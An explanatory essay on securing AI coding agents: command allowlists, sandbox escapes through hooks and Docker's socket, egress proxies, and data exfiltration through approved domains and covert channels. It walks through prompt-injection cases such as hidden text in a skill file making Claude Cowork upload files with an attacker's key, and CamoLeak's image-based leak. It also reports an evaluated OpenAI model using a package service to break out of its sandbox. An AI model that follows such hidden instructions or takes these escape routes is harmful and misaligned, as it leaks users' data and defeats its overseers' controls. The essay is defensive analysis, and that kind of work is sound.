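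Cursor's developers rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 3.0.0. The attacker doesn't always need the agent to write the file. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that a malicious project could already contain the hooks.

Cohen proposes two ways to close such a route. The simpler is to ask for approval before running any hook from the project folder, showing both the command and the file that supplied it. This adds another prompt that users may approve without reading. The stronger is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's own commands, but this would break any hook that needs wider access.

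Products also try to protect particular files. Google's Antigravity stopped its agent from changing Git's files and some of the editor's settings. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) got past this with a settings file that Antigravity didn't guard. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent wrote a task definition that the editor later ran automatically. Google downgraded this report for the same reason as the earlier Antigravity report.

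They also found that Cursor protected Git's settings only at their usual location, although Git lets a project keep them in a folder with a different name. Cursor's developers fixed this in version 3.0.0 as well. Both products gave the agent permission to write files and used a blocklist to protect certain ones, but each blocklist omitted a file or an alternative name.

A longer list of protected paths would still help. Cursor's *Run Modes* now includes Git settings, Git hooks and the editor's settings folder among the paths its sandbox protects. But the list can't cover ordinary source code, which the agent has to edit and the developer's tools may run automatically. Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that if a project reloads automatically after every change, the agent's code may run before anyone reviews it.

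### When a local service acts for the agent

An agent can also ask a program outside the sandbox to act on its behalf. Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, relies on a background service with administrator rights. Other programs send requests to this service through a socket, a local connection point. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) cites Docker's warning that only trusted users should control the service, because it can give a container access to any folder on the machine.

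The sandboxes in Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI deny everything by default, unlike Antigravity's. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, still escaped from all three on Macs running Docker Desktop. With network access turned on, the agent could connect to Docker's service and use it to start a container with extra privileges. From inside that container, the agent could read and change everything in the user's home folder. The sandbox blocked the agent's own process from writing there but did not control what Docker did.

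The three vendors responded differently to the same finding. Cursor's developers treated it as a high-severity flaw and fixed it. OpenAI paid for the report and agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but classified it as informational because it depended on the user's configuration. According to OpenAI, Codex's current permissions model blocks access to such sockets unless the user explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation already described the risk.

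Sandboxing tools still sometimes leave Docker available for convenience. AI-Jail, a sandboxing tool for agents, gave access to Docker by default until July 2026, when its developer made access opt-in. Snowflake's example settings for its own sandbox list Docker among the commands that always run outside it, though the usual approval rules still apply.

### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case with the same structure as the Docker one. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Administrators let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

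Customers could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that has more authority than its caller and uses that authority at the caller's prompting.

Hardy explains why checking the file name would not have solved the problem. If the compiler refused to write to any file in its own directory, it would block customers who had a legitimate right to write there. If it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the rule whenever a new one was added. The compiler's code for saving debugging information was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when the administrators gave the compiler permission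 to write in that directory.

Tymshare then added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have protected the billing file, but some other programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and not all authority concerned files.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give the compiler one.

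Docker's service instead accepts the name of a folder and opens that folder with its own authority. If the service used capabilities, an agent could share only folders it could already open, and a request for the user's home folder would fail. But redesigning existing software this way is a large job. Hardy warns that some systems added capabilities to their older permission schemes and lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

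An agent can itself be a confused deputy when it uses its user's authority to follow instructions from a web page. Remote services at approved network addresses can also be confused deputies, as Docker can.

### Checking the whole action

To address these problems, Lisichkin of Pillar Security proposed in January 2026 abandoning command allowlists altogether. In their July 2026 overview, Cohen and colleagues at the same company instead recommend that harnesses check the complete invocation and its possible side effects. That means checking a command's arguments, the folder it runs in, the settings it will load and the files it may change.

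A fuller check can work for a small number of well-understood commands, as in OpenAI's fix for Git and Anthropic's allowlist of arguments for Claude Code. The bug-fixing agent probably needs only a few forms of `git log`, so the developer could permit those and have the harness require approval for the rest.

The main drawback is maintenance. Fogel suggests blocking Git's dangerous options but points out that someone would have to audit every option Git has. Taking Git off the safe list avoids that work but leads to more approval prompts. Fogel also considers overriding the dangerous setting each time Git runs. This would have stopped the attacker's program from starting, but it would not have stopped the agent from overwriting the settings file.

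The test command is harder to judge because its effects depend on the code in the tests, which the agent may have just written, and no checker can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. Cursor tries to estimate the risk with a classifier, a small language model that reviews proposed actions. The classifier can read files on the user's machine, including a script that a command is about to run. According to Cursor's documentation, it can mistakenly allow harmful actions or block safe ones.

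This classifier is part of Auto-review, which became Cursor's recommended default in May 2026. In this mode, Cursor runs allowlisted actions immediately, without review. It runs other shell commands in the sandbox where possible and sends the remaining actions to the classifier. If a developer allowlists the test command to avoid prompts, the classifier can't check the tests before they run.

Cursor's documentation now describes the modes that use the allowlist or the classifier as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary." According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, this kind of warning has covered both since June 2026. In October 2025, the documentation already said that Cursor's developers did not consider the allowlist a security control. They fixed CVE-2026-22708 three months later.

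### Free execution inside an isolated machine

In January, Lisichkin proposed letting agents run any command in an isolated environment. Coding agents have to accept code as input, so he considers it hopeless to filter out every harmful piece of it. Users would no longer have to judge individual commands, and attackers would gain nothing by disguising them. Cursor already offers something close to this in its cloud agents, which run on their own machines and never require approval.

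Docker describes what would happen if someone repeated the environment-variable attack inside one of the sandboxes it sells. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so it is separate from the developer's computer in a way that a process restricted by Seatbelt or Landlock is not. The hidden instructions would still work, and the attacker's program would still run. But the program would not find the developer's home folder or private keys, and any changes it made to the shell's startup file would disappear when the sandbox was deleted.

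Docker also acknowledges several ways in which the sandbox remains connected to the outside:

- By default, the agent works on the developer's real project folder, so it can still change Git hooks and build files that the developer's own tools may run. An option gives the agent a separate copy instead.
- Programs inside can use the developer's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, although they cannot copy it. A service outside the sandbox answers their login requests, much like the compiler in Hardy's story.
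- Some agents share a store of reusable instructions, called skills, between sandboxes. An attacker who changes a skill in one sandbox can affect the next agent that loads it.
- Network traffic still needs rules about permitted destinations, and Docker warns that a long list of them comes close to allowing everything.

Closing these connections makes the agent less convenient to use. If it works on a separate copy of the project, the developer has to transfer its changes back to the original. Without the SSH key, it can't send code to a server that requires that key. The developer also has to set up the machine with the tools the job needs. Gregory recommends sandboxes but explains that Formal's engineers wanted to keep working on their own laptops for as long as possible, because fast feedback makes these agents useful.

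Isolation may also only delay the harm. If the developer copies the agent's changes to a laptop and runs the tests there, any malicious code in those tests runs with the developer's privileges. The developer needs to review the changes first or keep running the tests inside the isolated machine.

In his later post about Docker, Lisichkin gives less sweeping advice, recommending stronger containment together with "humans in the loop." That is hard to combine with removing every restriction on the agent. Both are possible if people stop approving routine commands inside the machine and review only actions that affect something outside it, such as a push to the company's server.

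No experiment has settled whether isolation or access control works better. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none compared the two on a shared benchmark. Most of the cases here come from companies that sell security products, and they show what attackers can do, not how often they do it. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, provides some independent support. Its rules excluded attacks that required unsafe or permissionless modes, but contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several of the entries against Claude Code and Codex duplicated flaws that the vendors already knew about.

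For an agent that edits and runs code, isolation is a better main defence than a command allowlist because it limits the damage from a malicious test even if nobody recognizes it as malicious. An allowlist can still reduce accidents and determine when the agent asks a person, but tests should never run outside the sandbox just because the test command is approved.

In the bug-fixing job, the access token would enter the isolated machine along with the code, so isolation alone would not protect it. Unless the developer removed the token first, whether an attacker could get it would depend on what the agent could send to the three approved domains.

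## Why an approved network address can still leak data

An attacker who steers the bug-fixing agent through hidden instructions can steal data through any of the three approved domains, whether the code host, the package library or the documentation site, if it accepts data from the agent and lets the attacker collect it. Whether the egress proxy can prevent this depends on how much of each request it can read.

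### What an egress proxy can read

Nearly all websites use HTTPS, which encrypts requests with a protocol called TLS. The cloud company Vercel sells sandboxes for running agents' code, and two of its publications describe how its filter handles such traffic: Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* and Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. Suppose a program in the sandbox uploads a file to the code host:

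1. The program looks up the code host's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of host names. The firewall checks this lookup against the list of approved domains.
2. The program opens a connection to that address, and the sandbox's host machine redirects the connection through the firewall.
3. The program begins the TLS handshake, in which the two ends agree on encryption keys. Its opening message contains the host name in plain text, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI).
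4. The firewall compares that name with the list and refuses the connection if the name isn't there.
5. If the name is on the list, the firewall passes on everything that follows without decrypting it. Only now does the program send the request itself, with the path, the account credentials and the file.

The firewall can therefore read the host name and measure how much data moves and when, but it can't detect which page the program asked for, which account it used or what it sent. Claude Code's sandbox routes traffic to its proxy differently, but Anthropic noted in October 2025 that this filter also restricts only domains and does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

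A program can also get past a host name check with a trick called domain fronting. The encrypted request contains a second copy of the host name, in a field called the Host header, and the program can put a different name there. If the approved site shares its servers with other sites, the request may reach one of those instead. Many providers reject requests whose two names differ, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default.

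A proxy has to decrypt a request to read all of it. The operator creates a certificate authority, an issuer of the certificates that prove a website's identity, and sets the sandbox to trust it. The program's encrypted connection then ends at the proxy, which can check the path, the method (roughly, whether the request fetches or sends something) and the headers. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it. Cloudflare (2026) also intercepts HTTPS traffic from its sandboxes and uses a separate certificate authority for each sandbox.

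Decrypting traffic at the proxy creates two problems. A program that has its own list of trusted certificate issuers won't connect until someone adds the proxy's issuer to that list. The proxy also handles every password and file in readable form, so a flaw in the proxy can expose them all.

### Approving a domain approves everything it offers

A proxy that reads only the host name applies a very simple rule, where *L* is the list of approved domains:

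allow(request) ⇔ host(request) ∈ *L*

A proxy that filters by host makes the same decision about every request to that host, whatever else the request contains. If it lets the agent download a file from a site, it also lets the agent upload a file there, delete one or log in to someone else's account, provided the site offers those functions.

Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function reachable through the domain. "Capability" is used loosely here, because a capability in Hardy's sense covers one object, while an approved domain covers every object on the site, under any account.

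Data can still leak when users approve domains one at a time. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to reach an unlisted domain, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. A user who permanently allows a domain so that the agent can download one file has also approved any later upload to it.

### How Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that blocked nearly all network destinations, but Anthropic had to allow access to its API, which programs use to communicate with Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also stores files, and it puts each uploaded file in the account that owns the request's API key.

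In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed how to exploit this in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file that posed as a skill for the agent. The file was of the kind people share on online forums, but it contained hidden text in one-point white type on a white background. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the documents with this skill, the hidden text instructed the agent to upload the largest file it could to Anthropic's API, and supplied the attacker's API key for the upload.

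The file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial US Social Security numbers, arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection, uploaded customer records when the instructions were hidden in a software integration guide.

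Anthropic already knew about the route because Johann Rehberger had reported it in Claude's code-execution tool in October 2025. He described it in *Claude Pirate* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but it also permitted access to Anthropic's API (Underhill, 2025, *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*). The name gave users no reason to expect a route for uploading files. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, an attacker could take up to 30 MB per file and upload multiple files. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue" instead of a security vulnerability, then accepted that such reports were in scope. It initially advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

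PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when Cowork came out. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk again after the demonstration and promised an update to the virtual machine.

Defences against prompt injection exist to catch attacks like this one, in which hidden text in a document told the agent to upload private files with a stranger's key. In its later account of the case, Anthropic concludes that defences in the model couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That is true of the phishing exercise, in which an employee pasted the harmful request into the prompt, but it is less convincing here. Still, those defences sometimes miss attacks, and when they missed this one, the network filter had no information that would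 have let it stop the upload.

### Checking the account as well as the address

Anthropic's repair was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, and the proxy passes a request only if the request carries that token. For this one domain, the rule becomes:

allow(request) ⇔ host(request) ∈ *L* and credential(request) = session token

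The attack worked because the file went to an account that the attacker could open. Hidden instructions can still fool the agent, but the proxy now rejects the request if it uses the attacker's key. If the agent uses the session's token instead, the upload stays within the user's own access and the attacker can't retrieve it.

Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers because a request from Cowork looks the same to the API as one from any other customer's program, and the attacker's key is valid. Only the virtual machine has the information to tell which session a request came from. This doesn't rule out putting the check on the computer that hosts the virtual machine, where Vercel runs its firewall. Code that takes full control of a Vercel sandbox still can't change or disable that firewall, whereas a proxy inside the virtual machine is presumably easier to tamper with.

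The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. Every other approved domain needs its own check, and the proxy has to recognise that site's credentials. If a site accepts uploads without a login, the proxy has no credential to check. The agent can also leak data using the session's own token, if that token allows it to share or publish something from the user's account. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving the token narrower permissions than the user has.

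The proxy's own code can also fail. Anthropic reports that the standard components of its sandboxes held up but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed, and its fix is another custom proxy.

A recent flaw in Docker's sandboxes could expose a developer's API keys to servers the developer hadn't approved. Docker keeps the keys outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests. When the developer approves an add-on, called a kit, Docker records which domains may receive the keys. But according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), it didn't check the destinations again on later runs. An attacker who distributed a malicious update to a kit could redirect requests to another server, and Docker would add the key without asking the developer. The logs didn't show that Docker had added a key. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including GitHub,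 OpenAI and Anthropic. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026.

Cowork's original proxy checked the destination but not the credential. Docker's proxy supplied the right credential but relied on an old check of the destination. A proxy needs to check the destination and credential together on every request.

### Sites where anyone can publish

Code hosts and package registries are built to store files in the account of whoever presents a key, and on most of them anyone can open an account. Docker warns that a rule permitting all of GitHub also permits the content its users put there, which agents could use to leak data. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* gives the examples of a package on a public registry and a gist, a short text file that anyone with a GitHub account can post.

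In the bug-fixing job, hidden instructions could include a login for the attacker's account on the code host, and the agent could use it to upload the project folder with the token inside. The attacker might not need an account there, because the agent could use the developer's token to post the token somewhere public.

Leaving these sites off the list is hard because programming jobs depend on them. Docker's "Balanced" policy permits AI providers' APIs, package managers, code hosts and container image registries, according to Docker's *Policies*. Anthropic's template for running Claude Code in a container permits GitHub, the npm package registry, Anthropic's API and several other services, including an error-logging service. The template's firewall filters by IP address, which gives even less information about a connection than a host name does.

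Some services give each customer a separate host name, which makes leaks easier to prevent. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, can give each storage area, or bucket, its own name. If a developer allows only the exact name of the company's bucket, the allowlist restricts both the site and the owner without decrypting any traffic. A wildcard that covers every bucket would remove that protection. Domain fronting could also bypass it if the service accepted requests whose Host header didn't match the host name used to open the connection. Vercel's firewall can prevent domain fronting by decrypting the traffic and rewriting the Host header to the approved name.

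Most code hosts put all their customers under one domain name, so the proxy has to decrypt requests and apply finer rules. For a package registry, it could permit downloads and refuse uploads. But Git sends data to the server even when it only fetches code, so a rule that blocked all sending would break ordinary downloads. The proxy has to recognise what each Git request does and which repository it concerns. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy the company built to do this, which checks that a push goes only to the configured branch before it attaches the real credential and forwards the push to GitHub. If the repository is public, though, a push to the right branch still publishes whatever it contains.

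Tuttle suggests installing packages during a trusted setup phase and removing access to the registry before any generated code runs. Vercel's firewall can change its policy this way without restarting the sandbox. This works well when the developer knows in advance what the job needs. If the agent needs another library partway through, it has to wait for someone to restore access.

Together, these measures would still let the bug-fixing agent download packages, push to one branch of one repository and read the documentation. They would block the uploads described above, but the agent could still encode data in its choice of pages to request.

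### Approved servers that make requests of their own

A proxy controls the connection between the sandbox and the approved server, but not the connections that the server itself makes. Many web services fetch an address supplied by a client, for example to import a file or preview a link. If the agent can make an approved service fetch an attacker's address, and can put data in that request, the service sends the data to the attacker. The service is then a confused deputy, using network access that the agent lacks. Anthropic's new proxy for Cowork blocks headers that would make Anthropic's API fetch something for the agent.

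In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a way to leak data from Vercel's sandbox through an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes the finding in general terms. The attack exploits how servers handle digital certificates. Code in the sandbox sends a specially made certificate to an approved server, and the certificate causes that server to send a request to a server the attacker controls. The data leaves the approved network even though the sandbox never contacts the attacker.

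Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, called the leak very hard to patch. He said Vercel told AIR that it needed time and wasn't sure how a fix would work. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, and no fix had been reported by early December 2026. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule it out.

AIR sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in presenting the flaw as serious. The attack also needs an approved server that will make the extra request, so the danger to a user depends on which domains are on the list. But Vercel's difficulty in finding a fix is believable, because the connection that carries the data to the attacker starts at someone else's server and never passes through Vercel's firewall.

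An operator who runs the approved service has more options, such as restricting where that service can connect. Companies often run their own package service, which fetches packages from the internet for machines that have no direct access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026. An OpenAI model under evaluation used a flaw in such a package service, which was on its sandbox's allowlist, to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's internal systems.

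### When an empty list permits everything

A mistake in the settings can also leave the network open without any attack on the proxy. Snowflake's sandbox for Cortex Code has a list of allowed domains that starts empty. According to Snowflake, an empty list permits every domain except those on a separate denylist. The sandbox is off by default, and a user who turns it on without changing the network settings gets limits on writing files but an open network. An empty list of writable folders is stricter and only lets commands write to the working folder.

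Removing an entry from an allowlist should never make it permit more. Snowflake's rule violates this, because deleting the last domain on the list expands access from that one domain to all domains. Cortex Code asks before every command by default, which gives some protection if the user reads the prompts. In its auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, and with an empty list they can contact any domain that the user hasn't denied.

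Snowflake's choice has some logic, because an empty filter means no filter in much other software, and some users may want only the file restrictions. But it is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and the people most likely to misread it are those who leave the list empty to block everything.

In Vercel's sandbox, an empty policy or one that only lists addresses to deny blocks all outgoing traffic, including DNS lookups. But a sandbox with no policy starts with full internet access.

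Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime once failed in the same way as Snowflake's setting, but by accident. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network restrictions, so sandboxed code could make requests outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*.

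Finer rules can fail open too. On Vercel's firewall, a developer can write a rule that adds the company's credential to requests under one path of an approved site. The firewall sends requests that match no rule, such as those to other paths, to the site unchanged. These requests could carry an attacker's key, as in the Cowork attack. To prevent this, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

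Before the agent starts, the operator can find many of these mistakes by testing the sandbox from inside with a few requests that the policy should refuse. One should go to an unlisted domain, and another to an approved domain with a key from a different account.

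## How permitted reads leak data piece by piece

For a secret to leak, the agent has to read it and then do something that an outsider can observe. Reading a file only copies it into the model's context, the text the model works from. If the bug-fixing agent opens the configuration file, the access token enters the context, and the company that runs the model receives it along with everything else the agent reads. An attacker learns nothing about the token until the agent takes a visible action that depends on it, which can be as ordinary as opening a page of documentation.

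### Reads that also send

A web fetch that only reads a page can still send data out, because the request contains the page's address and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the simplest way to exploit this. An attacker uses hidden instructions to get the agent to add private data to the address of a page on the attacker's site, then reads the data in the site's log.

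In the bug-fixing job, the egress proxy would refuse a request to the attacker's own site, so the attacker would need some way to observe requests to one of the three approved domains. Some sites make this easy. Before version 2.1.163, Claude Code's web-fetching tool could open any page on Hugging Face without asking the user, and Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), hidden instructions could direct the agent to fetch files from the attacker's own repositories there, so that the download counts would encode the contents of files, environment variables or command output. According to dyb's blog post *The Read-Only Lie* (2026), Anthropic fixed this by removing the site from the pre-approved list.

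Web fetches are only one observable action. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) catalogues the routes by which stolen data has reached attackers, and several of them look harmless:

- **Loading an image.** A chat window fetches an image from a server in order to display it, and the user doesn't have to click anything. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the image address pointed to an approved Microsoft service, which then contacted the attacker's server itself.
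- **Looking up a host name.** The lookup can carry data in the name, and many controls that block web traffic let it through.
- **Publishing text.** In one attack, an agent posted the contents of private emails as a public comment on GitHub.

Messaging apps can also leak data, because many of them fetch a preview of any link in a message. An agent can send data out by putting it in a link in a message to its own user. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is exposed to this by default when people use it through Telegram.

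Filters that look for secrets in outgoing text are easy to evade, because the agent can encode the text first. The security company Lasso demonstrated this on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed environment for OpenClaw. A malicious package got the agent to read a file of access keys and encode it as emoji, which GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not detect. According to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*, Nvidia replied that the attack was outside the scope of its bug bounty because the sandbox had behaved as configured. Nvidia's description is fair, but the attack was possible because the configuration allowed both the read and the connection.

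### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this difficulty before the web existed. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data on. The program might store the data where another program can read it, or hide it in something it is supposed to send, such as the customer's bill. It might also use a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication. Lampson's example was the load that the program puts on the machine, which other programs can measure.

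Later writers widened the term to include stored data, and GitLab's advisory classifies the Hugging Face flaw as a covert storage channel. A download counter is meant to show how popular a file is, but anyone who can raise it can use it to send data to anyone who can read it. A documentation site's log can also reveal the token to someone who reads the log, if the order in which the agent opens the pages depends on the token.

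Lampson concluded that a defender has to list every channel and block each one, and doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocklists of commands have the same problem. The channels dyb lists for agents are the addresses requested, their timing and order, which tools the agent calls, how often it calls them and what it writes in its visible reply.

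A known channel can still be hard to close without slowing the system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

Lampson's customer distrusted the program's owner. The developer in the example may have good reason to trust the company that makes the agent, but Lampson's analysis still applies because hidden instructions can make the agent work for somebody else.

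### Why lists miss the pattern

The rules described so far judge each request by itself. If the list permits a page, it permits it on the first request and on the fortieth, whatever the agent has read in between. A person reading the log might notice that the agent had opened forty unrelated documentation pages in a strange order, but the list doesn't record the order. To catch this, the harness would need a rule that takes earlier requests into account.

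In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker splits a secret into pieces. They gave a small open model (7 billion parameters) an API key and asked it to summarize a web page. The page contained hidden instructions to send the key to the attacker's server, either whole or in four pieces. The agent contacted the server in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw gave no sign of the attack.

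Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. When the agent fetched the page directly, the success rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where the instructions were on the page. The model had to keep track of several pieces, and it could make a mistake at each extra step.

In return, each request looked more innocent. Lan and colleagues report that the share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. This figure needs some caution because they report a share of only 15.8% for the first three requests, and by their definition, counting more requests can't lower the share. The measurement therefore can't have followed the definition exactly.

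One filter that Lan and colleagues describe blocks values that look random, but it checks only values longer than ten characters, so it would not check a four-character piece. Another looks for words such as "password" and "token", which a short piece is unlikely to contain. Lan and colleagues ran these filters only against unsplit keys, so the conclusion that splitting gets past them rests on how the filters work.

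The test also favoured the attacker. The key was already in the context, the system prompt was minimal and the model was weak. An allowlist of domains stopped every attempt, but the attacker's domain was plainly not on it. The experiment therefore supports using a domain list against unapproved sites, but it doesn't test a list whose approved sites an attacker can observe.

Checking each request with no record of earlier ones is also a problem for reads. Suppose one file in a project lists the company's servers, another records which software version each server runs, and a third describes a security flaw in one of those versions. A developer might reasonably permit all three, but together they identify a server that an attacker could break into. That conclusion first appears in the agent's context, not in any of the files, so no rule about a single file would protect it.

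In a similar case, demonstrated in July 2026, a researcher named Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal his home city, which he had never told it. According to dyb, Claude worked it out from the name of a high-school hackathon. Someone checking the stored facts one by one for an address would have found nothing to delete.

### How many requests a secret takes

It's possible to put an upper limit on this kind of leak. Suppose the agent can choose among *N* permitted addresses and an observer sees which one it requests each time. One request can distinguish *N* possible messages, two can distinguish *N* × *N*, and *k* requests can distinguish *N* multiplied by itself *k* times. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so the number of bits is the logarithm of that total to base 2:

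leaked bits ≤ log₂(*N*ᵏ) = *k* × log₂(*N*)

The formula leaves out the timing of requests. It also assumes that the observer knows what each address stands for, which the attacker can arrange by including that mapping in the hidden instructions.

The token in the bug-fixing job has 40 characters. If each character is chosen at random from an alphabet of 64, it carries log₂(64) = 6 bits, so the whole token carries 240 bits. With 64 permitted addresses, the agent can assign one character to each address and send the token in 40 requests. If only two addresses are permitted, it has to send one bit per request, which takes 240 requests. The table assumes ten requests an hour.

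| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for the token | Time at ten an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 | 24 hours |
| 8 | 3 | 80 | 8 hours |
| 64 | 6 | 40 | 4 hours |
| 4,096 | 12 | 20 | 2 hours |

A real attack might need more requests than these minimums. A model may lose its place while encoding the data, as in the experiment by Lan and colleagues, but an agent that can run code can use a short program to do the encoding.

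The observer may also see less than the formula assumes. Someone who can read only download counts learns how often the agent fetched each file but not in what order, so 40 requests to 64 files can carry at most about 96 bits, far fewer than the token's 240. The attacker can get around this by preparing a separate set of 64 files for each of the 40 positions. That takes 2,560 files, but the agent still makes only 40 requests, and the counts alone reveal the whole token.

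### What shorter lists and slower requests change

Shortening the allowlist slows the leak less than proportionally, because the leak rate depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Cutting the list from 64 addresses to two makes the theft only six times slower.

An agent can leak data even if the list has only one address, by choosing when to make requests. The choice of address then carries no information, since log₂(1) is zero, but the timing still can. If the attacker and the agent divide the day into six-minute slots, a request in a slot can mean one and no request can mean zero. That gives one bit per slot, so the token gets out in 24 hours, as it does with two addresses and no use of timing. In practice, delays would cause errors that the attacker would have to allow for. Timing can also reveal information that nobody is deliberately sending. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues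 (2026) identified which of two approval settings an agent was using with about 94% accuracy, just by timing their own program on the same graphics processor.

Size limits matter most when the agent can write its own addresses. A policy that permits a whole domain usually permits any text after the domain name, so *N* is enormous and one long address can hold the entire token. If the harness limited the part the agent writes to four characters from the same alphabet, each request could carry at most 24 bits, and sending the token would take ten requests. If the agent can only choose addresses from a fixed list, limiting their length does nothing, because the information is carried by which address the agent picks.

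A rate limit slows the leak. Halving the permitted rate doubles the time the leak takes, which gives the developer longer to notice it or to replace the token. A cap on the total number of requests is more effective because it limits how much can leak. If the agent could make only ten requests in a session, with 64 addresses to choose from, the attacker would get at most 60 bits, or ten characters of the token, and the other 30 characters would be far too many to guess.

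But a cap that protects a long random token may not protect a short secret. A four-digit code contains about 13.3 bits, so three requests are enough to leak it. One request can leak a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a company plans to sell a division. A cap is also much less useful if it resets each session, since four sessions of ten requests could carry the full 240 bits.

Tight limits on requests also get in the way of the agent's work. A programmer learning an unfamiliar library may open dozens of pages in an afternoon, and an agent can do the same in minutes. A developer who limits the agent to ten requests an hour will probably soon raise the limit.

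None of these measures stops the leak completely. That would require everything the outsider can observe to be the same whatever the secret was. The agent could achieve this by making no visible requests, by making only a sequence of requests that was fixed before it read anything private, or by never reading the secret.

### CamoLeak and ZombieAgent

Two published attacks used this method against products that had already blocked the simpler one, in which the agent adds data to an address.

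GitHub's Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code, could display images. GitHub doesn't let the chat page load images directly from outside sites. It routes them through a proxy called Camo, which fetches an image only if its address carries a cryptographic signature from GitHub. A model can't produce a valid signature, so hidden instructions couldn't leak private data by getting Copilot to write it into a new image address.

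*CamoLeak* describes how a Legit Security researcher got past this in June 2025. He had GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol, and put them in an invisible comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a project. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot followed instructions in the comment to reproduce private text as a row of these images. The user's browser loaded them in order, and the researcher's server recorded which ones it sent. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing.

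Copilot worked with the permissions of the user who asked the question, so it could read that user's private projects. In the demonstration, it leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. The researcher also got it to search a user's code for a cloud access key and send back the result. He rated the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.6 out of 10. By August 14, 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat. This closed the channel completely, and it was practical because a chat assistant for programmers can work without images. It would be harder to cut off a coding agent's access to web pages in the same way.

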